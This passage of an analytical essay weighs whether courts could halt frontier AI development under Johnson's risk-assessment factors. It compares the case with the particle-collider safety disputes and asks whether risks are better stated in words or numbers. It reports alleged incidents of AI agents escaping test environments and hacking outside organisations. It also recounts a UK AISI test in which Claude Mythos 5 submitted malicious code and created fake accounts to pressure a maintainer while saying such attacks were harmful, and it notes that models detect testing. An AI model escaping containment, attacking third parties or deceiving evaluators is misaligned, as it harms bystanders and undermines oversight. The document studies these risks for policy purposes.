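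The critics' stronger objection is that under the EU code, California's law and the developers' own frameworks, each company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether it has stayed within that limit. Regulators could set the limit without using probabilities, by writing the capability thresholds themselves and listing scenarios that every developer has to answer. They could also give outside reviewers the final say on whether the answers are good enough. Anthropic accepts much of this in its policy, writing that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

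## What happens when the qualitative test is applied to AI?

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Like the collider's opponents, they want a judge to act before a catastrophe nobody has observed. But CERN's physicists insisted their machine was safe, whereas leaders of these companies have themselves warned of the catastrophe.

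Johnson's five factors are still a scholar's proposal, so the judge does not have to use them. But they are worth trying on this case because Johnson named AI in 2021 as one of the next fields where courts would have to deal with uncertain risks.

### What the nonprofits allege

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

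- building AI that repeatedly improves itself
- trying to create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people, or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers might lose control of

The advocacy groups also argue that the AI companies are creating a public nuisance. The order they want would stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

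Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by alleging that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI allegedly found out only days later. The complaint also alleges that other agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts.

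The complaint is one side's account, but its central event has outside support. Swenson, reporting for the Associated Press, also writes that OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own in July. The plaintiffs also cite reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of similar events, but this is weaker evidence because an event under investigation may turn out to be nothing. Even if every incident happened as the plaintiffs describe, that would show that AI systems break into computers without anyone telling them to, not that they could kill everyone.

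Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A day after the lawsuit was filed, no defendant had answered it in court and no judge had ruled.

Before this case began, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* described lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens, which its headline summed up as "not so fast". Standing may be less of an obstacle here than it was for the collider's critics. California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models, while the collider's critics had no comparable loss. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation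 can lose money in this way, in a case that the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna.

The incidents also let the nonprofits point to harm of a familiar kind that may already have happened, which the collider's critics never could. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, litigation consultant Jorge Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. But the hacking is a stronger argument for an order against deploying systems that hack than for a ban on all new models. To get the wider order, the plaintiffs have to connect the incidents to a far worse future, and for that they rely heavily on the defendants' own words.

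### The executives' warnings

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. Elon Musk of SpaceX has said that AI could cause "civilization destruction". The complaint also quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a milder remark by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about keeping control of superintelligence.

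The plaintiffs conclude from these quotations that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being, but the quotations don't quite support that. Only Amodei's includes a number, and a future could go really, really badly without human extinction. Altman's remark is 11 years old and sounds at least half joking.

The plaintiffs rely on these statements, but they also argue that the companies do not understand their own systems. If they are right, Amodei's 25% is no more a measurement than the survey answers that varied with the wording of the question. A judge could reasonably treat his statement as evidence that an informed insider takes the danger seriously, and ignore the number.

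How much weight even that deserves depends on why he said it. People usually give more weight to a statement that hurts the speaker. A company that warns that its own product is dangerously powerful seems to be hurting itself, but it is also advertising the product's power. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that Anthropic's cautions over its Mythos models were either "the greatest marketing hype ever" or an appropriate level of caution, and more likely somewhere in between. People in the industry had told him that the tool was good and useful, but not magical.

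The two motives can coexist, so a court probably won't get very far by arguing about which one is real. It would do better to look at what the companies have given up because of the danger. In September, after Florida asked a judge to restrict OpenAI, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. A company gives up far more by pausing than by giving an interview, though OpenAI was already being sued when it announced its pause.

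The complaint quotes a document that Anthropic filed two days earlier for its stock market listing. According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. This is weak evidence that Anthropic considers such an incident likely, because companies that are going public list every serious risk they can think of, partly so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned. The statement is also about how large the harm could be, and insurers can be unable to cover a harm that is extremely unlikely.

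However, it does matter for the choice of remedy. Courts generally let people do risky things and make them pay for any damage afterwards. If the company and all its insurers together couldn't pay, damages would not compensate the victims or give the company enough reason to be careful. That is a good argument for intervening beforehand, and it doesn't require a probability, but it doesn't by itself show that the intervention should be a halt.

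### Two juries in 2026

Two other cases that year raised the question of how much a jury should hear about AI catastrophe.

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, and they refused. A jury convicted one of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of two trespassing and business-interference offences, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, or about a week after credit for time served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She began serving it on 14 August. International Business Times UK's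 *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person to go to jail over an anti-AI protest.

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. She had subpoenaed Altman to testify about the danger, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. When the trial began, the judge had not decided whether to allow the defence. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the trial would probably take ten days if the judge allowed the defence and less if not (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

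It is unclear what the judge decided. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), writes that the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that jurors heard the argument. The prosecutor's statement does not mention necessity. Either way, the verdict is poor evidence of what the jurors thought about AI. A defendant who pleads necessity normally has to show that there was no lawful alternative, and the police had offered Kaufmyn one a few feet away, so even a juror who was terrified of superintelligence could have convicted her.

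In the other case, Musk accused his former partners at OpenAI of looting the nonprofit they had founded together by turning it into a for-profit company. His expert witness, Berkeley professor and leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, described possible catastrophes in a written report. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that Musk's lawyer called it "more than a little ironic" to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible".

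A federal judge sorted AI scenarios into credible and not credible without using a probability or Johnson's factors. But she was deciding what a jury should hear in a dispute about a company's structure. The nonprofits' case is about the danger itself, so a judge could not avoid it in the same way.

### The five factors

Johnson built his test around a federal rule under which a judge considers whether the plaintiff has raised serious questions. The nonprofits sued in state court, where a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction weighs the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The test's factors could still help the judge do this, but they could not make up for a weak legal claim, and no statute prohibits developing artificial general intelligence.

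A more basic difficulty is that the plaintiffs mainly want to stop future models, which have no safety assessment to examine. CERN's assessment covered one machine, whereas AI developers assess the models they have already built and promise to assess later ones in turn. A judge would therefore have to apply the factors to the companies' past work and ask whether it gives any reason to trust that promise.

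Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, because it publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders criticise them. A judge should count a missing assessment against a company at least as much as a flawed one. Otherwise, only companies that publish their assessments can do badly on the test, and other developers will learn to publish nothing.

The theory behind AI safety assessments is new and changing quickly, so developers do badly on that factor. Nobody can predict from first principles what a larger model will do, and risk modellers disagree about which methods are best. Developers can reply that they rely more on observation than on theory, just as people safely used many medicines before anyone knew how they worked. That reply is fair for a model that millions of people have been using for months, but much weaker for a new model that can do things its predecessors could not.

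The best recent evidence about faulty work comes from a test that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, however, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's response, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

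The incident weakens any safety argument that relies on what a model says about right and wrong, because Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and attacked anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the result less reassuring. However, the safeguards were off, so the incident doesn't show what customers could have got the model to do. The institute and Anthropic also investigated and published within about three months, whereas the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the Brookhaven collider's safety argument had gone unrepaired for five years while the machine ran.

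Credulity and neglect are harder to assess from outside. Executives who talk about the end of civilisation can hardly be accused of failing to imagine it, but they could still ignore signs of danger. *Columbia*'s managers knew that foam was hitting the shuttle, and they stopped treating it as a warning because it had happened so often without disaster. If AI companies recorded hundreds or thousands of incidents in which their systems acted without permission, the important question is what they did after the first few. The complaint's claim that OpenAI took days to notice the July escape, if true, is worse for the company than the escape, because a plan to catch misbehaving systems depends on somebody noticing. A court could order the companies to hand over internal messages from those weeks, which no outside reviewer can do.

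AI developers are less independent than CERN's physicists, who had careers at stake but did not stand to make fortunes from the collider. NTD puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it assessed its own models. However, AI has more potential outside assessors. Johnson turned to the assessors mainly because he doubted that anyone could find a disinterested expert on the collider. For AI there are several candidates, including METR, which has reviewed unpublished evidence and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and the UK institute, which is part of a government. They still depend on the companies for access to the models, which limits their independence, though less than a salary would.

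Fraud mattered least in the collider case but may matter more for AI. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is, though no court has decided whether that is true. Even if everyone at every company is honest, the system under test can produce misleading evidence, which Johnson had no cause to consider with colliders. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being inspected, and the July test shows that at least one model would create false identities to achieve its goal. Assessors who rely on a model's good behaviour, or on its help in checking their argument, therefore have to allow for misleading evidence from the model even when they trust each other.

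### Where the collider comparison fails

Johnson thought that pure research was the hardest case for the law because scientists at the frontier "run toward the unknown unknowns". Banks, drug companies and engineers try to avoid surprises, so their interests are roughly the same as a regulator's. AI developers both avoid surprises and seek them. A company that sells software to hospitals and banks does not want it to hack anyone, but the same company trains larger models partly to find out what they can do. The commercial motive probably improves safety more once a product is on sale than in the laboratory, and the July escape allegedly began inside OpenAI.

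AI also produces evidence about its risks as it develops. The collider's years of safe operation proved little, since a black hole could have been growing slowly all along. But developers release AI models one after another, and each provides some evidence about the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario. A regulator can watch for bad signs and tighten the rules in response. The plaintiffs give a good reason not to take too much comfort in this, which is that today's systems are "the least capable they will ever be". Ten harmless models are good evidence about an eleventh of similar ability, but much weaker evidence if the eleventh is the first that could defeat attempts to shut it down.

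AI also differs from the collider in its benefits. Delaying the collider would have deprived physicists of some knowledge and some years of their careers. A long halt to AI could delay treatments for people who are ill now, and a court that stopped development would be responsible for those losses as well. For Johnson, the balance of hardships always favors stopping an experiment that might end the world. A judge who weighed extinction against delayed treatments would stop AI too, but the same reasoning would stop every model, however good its safety case, and the test would become the kind of rule that Pascal's mugger exploits. Because AI has practical benefits, the judge has to ask which restrictions would reduce the danger while doing the least harm, a question that hardly came up with the collider.

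There was also only one collider of that size. The nonprofits' suit covers five companies, and an order from a California court would not bind developers in China. Swenson notes that President Trump favours fast development to stay ahead of foreign competitors. Whether a halt would make the world safer therefore depends on the opposite scenario, in which a less careful developer takes the lead, and none of Johnson's factors covers that scenario.

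A court order might make it easier for the five companies to slow down. Each has a reason not to slow down alone, and agreeing to slow down together is legally risky. The companies are being sued for not stopping, and CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a separate suit claiming that they broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. If a judge imposed the same limits on all of them, they would not need an agreement.

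### Does the test justify a halt?

In the earlier collider case, a judge could do little besides let the machine run, limit its energy or stop it. There are many more options for AI, and governments are already trying some of them. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios and Euronews, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the EU's AI Office has asked both for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. In June, the American government made Anthropic withdraw two new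 models without a trial by imposing export controls on them.

Florida's request could be met by finding a competent overseer. The eight states' condition, which requires ensuring that a self-improving system is aligned with human values, would in practice ban developing one, because nobody knows how to ensure this. A judge who wants to restrict development without halting it has to set a standard that a careful company could meet.

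Johnson's factors, applied to the developers' record, give good reasons not to take a company's word that its next model will be safe. The theory is immature, recent tests have exposed bad assumptions, and the assessors have a great deal of money at stake. Johnson wrote in 2009 that a single factor could be enough for an injunction, so a judge who followed him literally could already order a halt. But an assessment may still be correct even when there are good reasons to distrust it. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research without calling the risk high.

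The factors do support getting an assessment from someone else. A court could order a company not to release a model until a reviewer with full access has accepted the safety case for it. If the reviewer rejected the safety case, the company would have to improve it or leave the model unreleased. The halt would apply to one model, for a stated reason, and would end when the company resolved the reviewer's objection. Judges are used to this sort of arrangement, and it doesn't require them to decide whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

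The plaintiffs could object that a review before release comes too late. The agents in the July incident allegedly escaped from inside OpenAI, and a system that can get out of the laboratory could do so before the review. The objection is serious, and the answer is to begin the review before training and continue it while the company uses the model internally. That would be slower and more intrusive, and the companies would certainly resist it.

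Independent reviewers can also make mistakes. The UK institute ran a test with the safeguards off and internet access on, which let Mythos 5 attack a stranger's software project. The institute had no shares to sell or product to protect, so it would have done well on independence, the factor that a court finds easiest to judge, but someone still needed to check whether the test environment was sealed.

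## What is lost when numerical probabilities are dropped?

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report to Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and he authorised the invasion, which failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story. A court or regulator could make Kennedy's mistake if an outside reviewer wrote only that the danger from a new AI model was "low".

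### What does "very unlikely" mean?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments, tried to prevent such misunderstandings by defining its words. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how ordinary readers understood these words, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. The readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each word, readers' interpretations came closer to the panel's definitions, and readers distinguished better between the words. People reading in different languages also agreed more with each other.

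Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended, which is especially misleading for tail risks. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 20% when the writer meant 1% multiplies the expected number of deaths by 20. Institutions also define the same words differently. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, so they would apply it to a 15% chance, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would not. People also agree less about what such words mean when they read them in a political forecast than when they see them on their own.

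Writers can easily repair this loss by printing a range beside each word, but the range can be too wide to be useful. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Both count as "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale, so the two groups would have seemed to agree even though their estimates differed by a factor of about eight.

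Numerical probabilities can be unclear too. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) notes that the panel uses both frequentist and Bayesian statistics to calculate its likelihoods. Roughly, frequentists treat a probability as how often something happens in repeated trials, and Bayesians treat it as how strongly someone should believe it. Neither definition fits all of the panel's figures, and Dethier concludes that they express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to some method. A reader who sees "90%" therefore still needs to know which method produced it. Similarly, a probability of "AI catastrophe" is unclear unless the reader knows how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

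### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues studied whether percentages in forecasts give readers real information that words would leave out. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The data covered 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

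Everyone had answered in percentages, so the researchers could work out how accurate the forecasts would have been in coarser categories. They tried two categories, because an analyst who writes "we judge" implies only that something is probably true. They also tried three, to match low, moderate and high confidence, and seven, to match the phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend. Coarser categories consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

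Forecasts can lose accuracy when words replace percentages. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 55% chance to each of 100 events, of which 55 happen, and a 95% chance to each of another 100, of which 95 happen. A colleague calls all 200 events "likely", and readers take this to mean 75%, which is the share that happen. The readers have the right average, but they can't tell the near certainties from the events that were only slightly more likely than not. A common scoring method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. The percentages score 0.1475 and the word scores 0.1875, which is about 27% worse.

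Friedman and colleagues found that the extra precision in forecasts was useful even without very high or very low probabilities, and not only for short-term forecasts. Forecasters did not need to be unusually educated or good with numbers to provide it. There were good reasons to expect a different result. Rounding overconfident forecasts towards the middle might make them more accurate, and a leading textbook on intelligence analysis doubts that an analyst who says 70% instead of 60% is expressing anything more than a stronger gut feeling.

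But the tournament lasted four years, and its organisers accepted only questions precise enough for a judge to record the answer. A question about an AI takeover by 2100 is harder to define precisely and covers decades. The study is good evidence that people can tell 60% from 70% when predicting elections and missile tests, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can tell 2% from 5% when predicting the loss of human control.

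This kind of score also understates how much rounding matters when the probability is tiny. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 5%, the average penalty is only about 0.0024, far smaller than in the invented example. Yet anyone who multiplies the forecast by the number of lives at stake will get an expected death toll 50 times too high, which can completely change a decision.

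### Putting risks in the wrong order

Many organisations sort their risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. The EU's code of practice allows companies to describe a risk this way, for example as unlikely with high impact. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can put risks in the wrong order.

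A risk grid might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. A risk is "high" if it is in the upper half of both scales, "medium" if it is in the upper half of only one, and "low" otherwise. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.6 is high, and its expected loss, probability times severity, is 0.36. A risk with a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.49 is only medium, but its expected loss is 0.47. An official who dealt with high risks first would therefore start with the one with the smaller expected loss.

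That could be bad luck near a boundary, and a finer grid would reduce it. The problem is much worse when more severe harms are less likely. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium, with an expected loss of 0.035. Every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the official would do better by choosing at random.

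The worst catastrophic harms are usually the least likely, but a grid of likelihood and severity tends to put all catastrophic risks in its top severity category. In Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI experts, the definition of catastrophe began at a million deaths. A 30% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing all eight billion would both count as catastrophic, and the grid would rank the first higher because it is more likely. But the first has an expected 300,000 deaths, and the second 80 million.

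Defenders of scenario judgement can answer that Cox's examples assume the probabilities are known. If a probability might be anything from 0.01% to 10%, multiplying a guess by the severity can rank risks just as wrongly as the grid does, and people may trust the result more because it looks like a calculation. Scenario judgement also doesn't require a grid. People can compare two scenarios directly, step by step, and write down why one seems more serious.

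Comparing scenarios directly works well for two, but Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 kinds of AI risk, which make 276 pairs to compare. A regulator with that many risks will probably sort them into categories. It can at least divide the top severity category more finely, because people can often say whether a scenario would kill a million people or everyone even when they have no idea how likely it is.

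### Believable stories

Scenario judgement also requires people to think through detailed stories, and detail can make a story seem likelier than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters and planners at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome includes the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the story more convincing because it supplies a reason for the break in relations.

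Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In another experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Imagining having it made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely if the symptoms were vague. If AI scenarios work the same way, people may worry too much about the ones films have made familiar and too little about the ones that are hard to picture.

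Working through detailed scenarios can lead even experts to give probabilities that are too high in total. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists did this for places they knew well, including the possible break-up of Canada. After the exercises, the specialists' probabilities for a set of outcomes that covered every possibility without overlapping added up to well over 100%, when they should have added up to exactly 100%. The specialists who drew on many different ideas, who were usually Tetlock's better forecasters, were the most affected, probably because they could see some merit in every scenario.

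Arithmetic can correct intuitions that overestimate or underestimate a risk. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Most people would probably find a story made of such likely steps more convincing than that. Suppose instead that there are ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 5% chance. Someone who examined them separately might dismiss every one, but the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of disaster.

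The second calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all ten would happen together or not at all, perhaps because they all require an AI system with the same hidden aim, the total is only 5%. If no two could happen together, it is 50%. Choosing between these figures requires examining the scenarios to see what the routes have in common.

Using numbers does not prevent these mistakes. The forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's specialists all gave numbers and still made them, but the psychologists could see from the numbers that something was wrong. An expert who gives each of three competing outcomes a 50% chance has contradicted themselves, but could call each one "quite possible" without contradiction. Counting a scenario's unsupported steps gives some protection against an overly convincing story, because each added detail needs support. It does not protect against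 the mistake of dismissing many weak routes one at a time.

### How CERN's words changed

A forecaster who calls a disaster "unlikely" can never be clearly wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. A single forecast of 3% has the same problem, but a long series of numerical forecasts can be tested for calibration. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, recommend tournaments partly because entrants have to replace "vague verbiage" with numbers that can be tested.

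People can also strengthen a verbal conclusion as they pass it on. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), the main work on whether CERN's collider could make a dangerous black hole, concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". This allows for a risk too small to matter. CERN's safety group relied on that work, but its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) said such black holes would present "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then reviewed both documents, and its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* called the result "a much stronger safety proof".

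Johnson thinks the safety group went considerably further than the paper it relied on, and its wording was indeed stronger, but the wording did not simply get stronger each year. As Ellis and colleagues mention, CERN's 2003 study had already found no basis for "any conceivable threat". CERN's case against dangerous black holes then relied on Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. By 2008 it also had evidence from white dwarf stars, which made the argument much better, but the conclusion could hardly be stated more confidently. Someone who read only the conclusions would not have known that the argument had improved. A probability bound that fell from, say, one in 1,000 to one in a million would have shown the improvement.

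The physicists had a reason for avoiding numbers. After Ellis gave a talk at CERN in 2008, a colleague said he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The colleague recalled that earlier critics had multiplied whatever probability the physicists computed by the number of casualties. Johnson adds that CERN's chief scientist told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, not that it was very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees said publicly that the risk was no more than one in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and got a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

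### The Brookhaven bound

Ellis's colleague was probably thinking of the argument over Brookhaven's collider. Some people feared it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. In 1999 the laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess this danger. They argued from theory that such a disaster could not happen, then looked for evidence that did not depend on the theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon long ago.

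The physicists used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk. The limit depended on assumptions about how strangelets would be produced, and under one set of assumptions it was about one in 10,000 over the collider's planned ten years of operation. The physicists wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) replied that "no sane person" would try to reassure the public with such a figure. With six billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone means 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, the physicists refined their calculation, which lowered the ceiling to one in 100,000, and removed the word "comfortable" from their paper. In the revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues declined to decide how high a ceiling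 was acceptable and said the case for safety rested on physical theory.

Even the lower ceiling allows 60,000 expected deaths. Three CERN physicists had used different evidence to get a ceiling of one in 50 million, which allows 120. Kent argued that this ceiling was not good enough by itself either, because the government would never have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. He also cited British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would kill about five people. For an accident that would kill everyone, the same standard gives a limit of about one in a thousand trillion a year. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, makes a similar comparison with American regulators, who often act on a one-in-a-million chance of a single death.

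One of the CERN physicists called it "absurd" to multiply an upper bound on the risk by the world's population. He had a point, because an upper bound is not an estimate, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. But Kent was answering people who had said that the bounds alone were reassuring enough. He thought people should test that claim by asking whether they would still go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allowed. His argument does not show that the collider was dangerous.

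Kent also made a mistake, giving the physicists' ceiling as one in 5,000 in the published version of his article. Johnson repeated that figure in 2009, but when he later tried to derive it from the physicists' paper, he couldn't. He wrote to Kent, who corrected it to one in 10,000 in 2015. Johnson, a law professor, could find this error in a physicist's article because he could recalculate the number, which he could not have done with the phrase "no conceivable danger".

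Still, a correctable number is useful only if someone acts on the correction. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval for the experiment based on the revised paper, or to tell the press about the revision. In April 2003, almost three years after the revision, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

### When a number is worse than none

A number can also make an assessment worse. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer years later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had shown it to be slightly less. Kent could find nothing to support this figure. The physicists had shown from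 well-established principles why the reaction would die out, without estimating a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". The verbal argument was convincing, but the number made it seem that the scientists had knowingly risked a global catastrophe.

Intelligence agencies have cited false precision as a reason for preferring words to numbers. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry in experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who read verbal ones.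 But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

Another danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of UN countries were African. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. A widely quoted 10% chance of AI catastrophe could influence later estimates in the same way, even if the person who first gave it was guessing. Assessors can reduce this effect by writing down their own figures before they see anyone else's. Giving up numbers would remove this kind of anchor, but whichever story people had most recently imagined would still influence them.

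### Which losses matter for AI policy?

Precision matters most for the early steps of a scenario, because forecasts about them can be checked within a year or two. Examples include how many AI agents will escape from their test environments, or when a model will pass a capability threshold. Forecasters who use percentages for these questions can learn from their mistakes, and regulators can find out which forecasters to trust. Very little is lost by not distinguishing a 2% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 from a 3% chance.

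Officials need to know whether a risk is above or below the break-even probability. In the invented table for AI policy, with its serious scenario left out, letting companies continue was the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 2.1%. The climate panel defines "very unlikely" as zero to 10%, so an official who fully trusted that description would still not know what to do, whereas "below 1%" would be enough to decide. A verbal category is precise enough for a decision if its whole range falls on one side of the threshold. Many categories would fail this test because nobody chose them for making decisions.

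Without probabilities, two organisations can describe a risk in the same words and mean different things, which is already a problem. METR and Anthropic, for example, agreed that the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". If Anthropic meant one in 100,000 and METR meant one in 200, their estimates differed by a factor of 500, and the public would have no way of knowing. Each could have added a range in one sentence. The ranges would have been rough guesses, but readers could have seen whether they were similar.

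Ranking the risks matters more to governments than to companies. A company that signs the EU's code has to examine all four risks the code lists, regardless of which is largest. But a government with a limited number of inspectors has to decide where to send them, and a grid that doesn't distinguish a million deaths from eight billion could lead it to neglect the risk of extinction.

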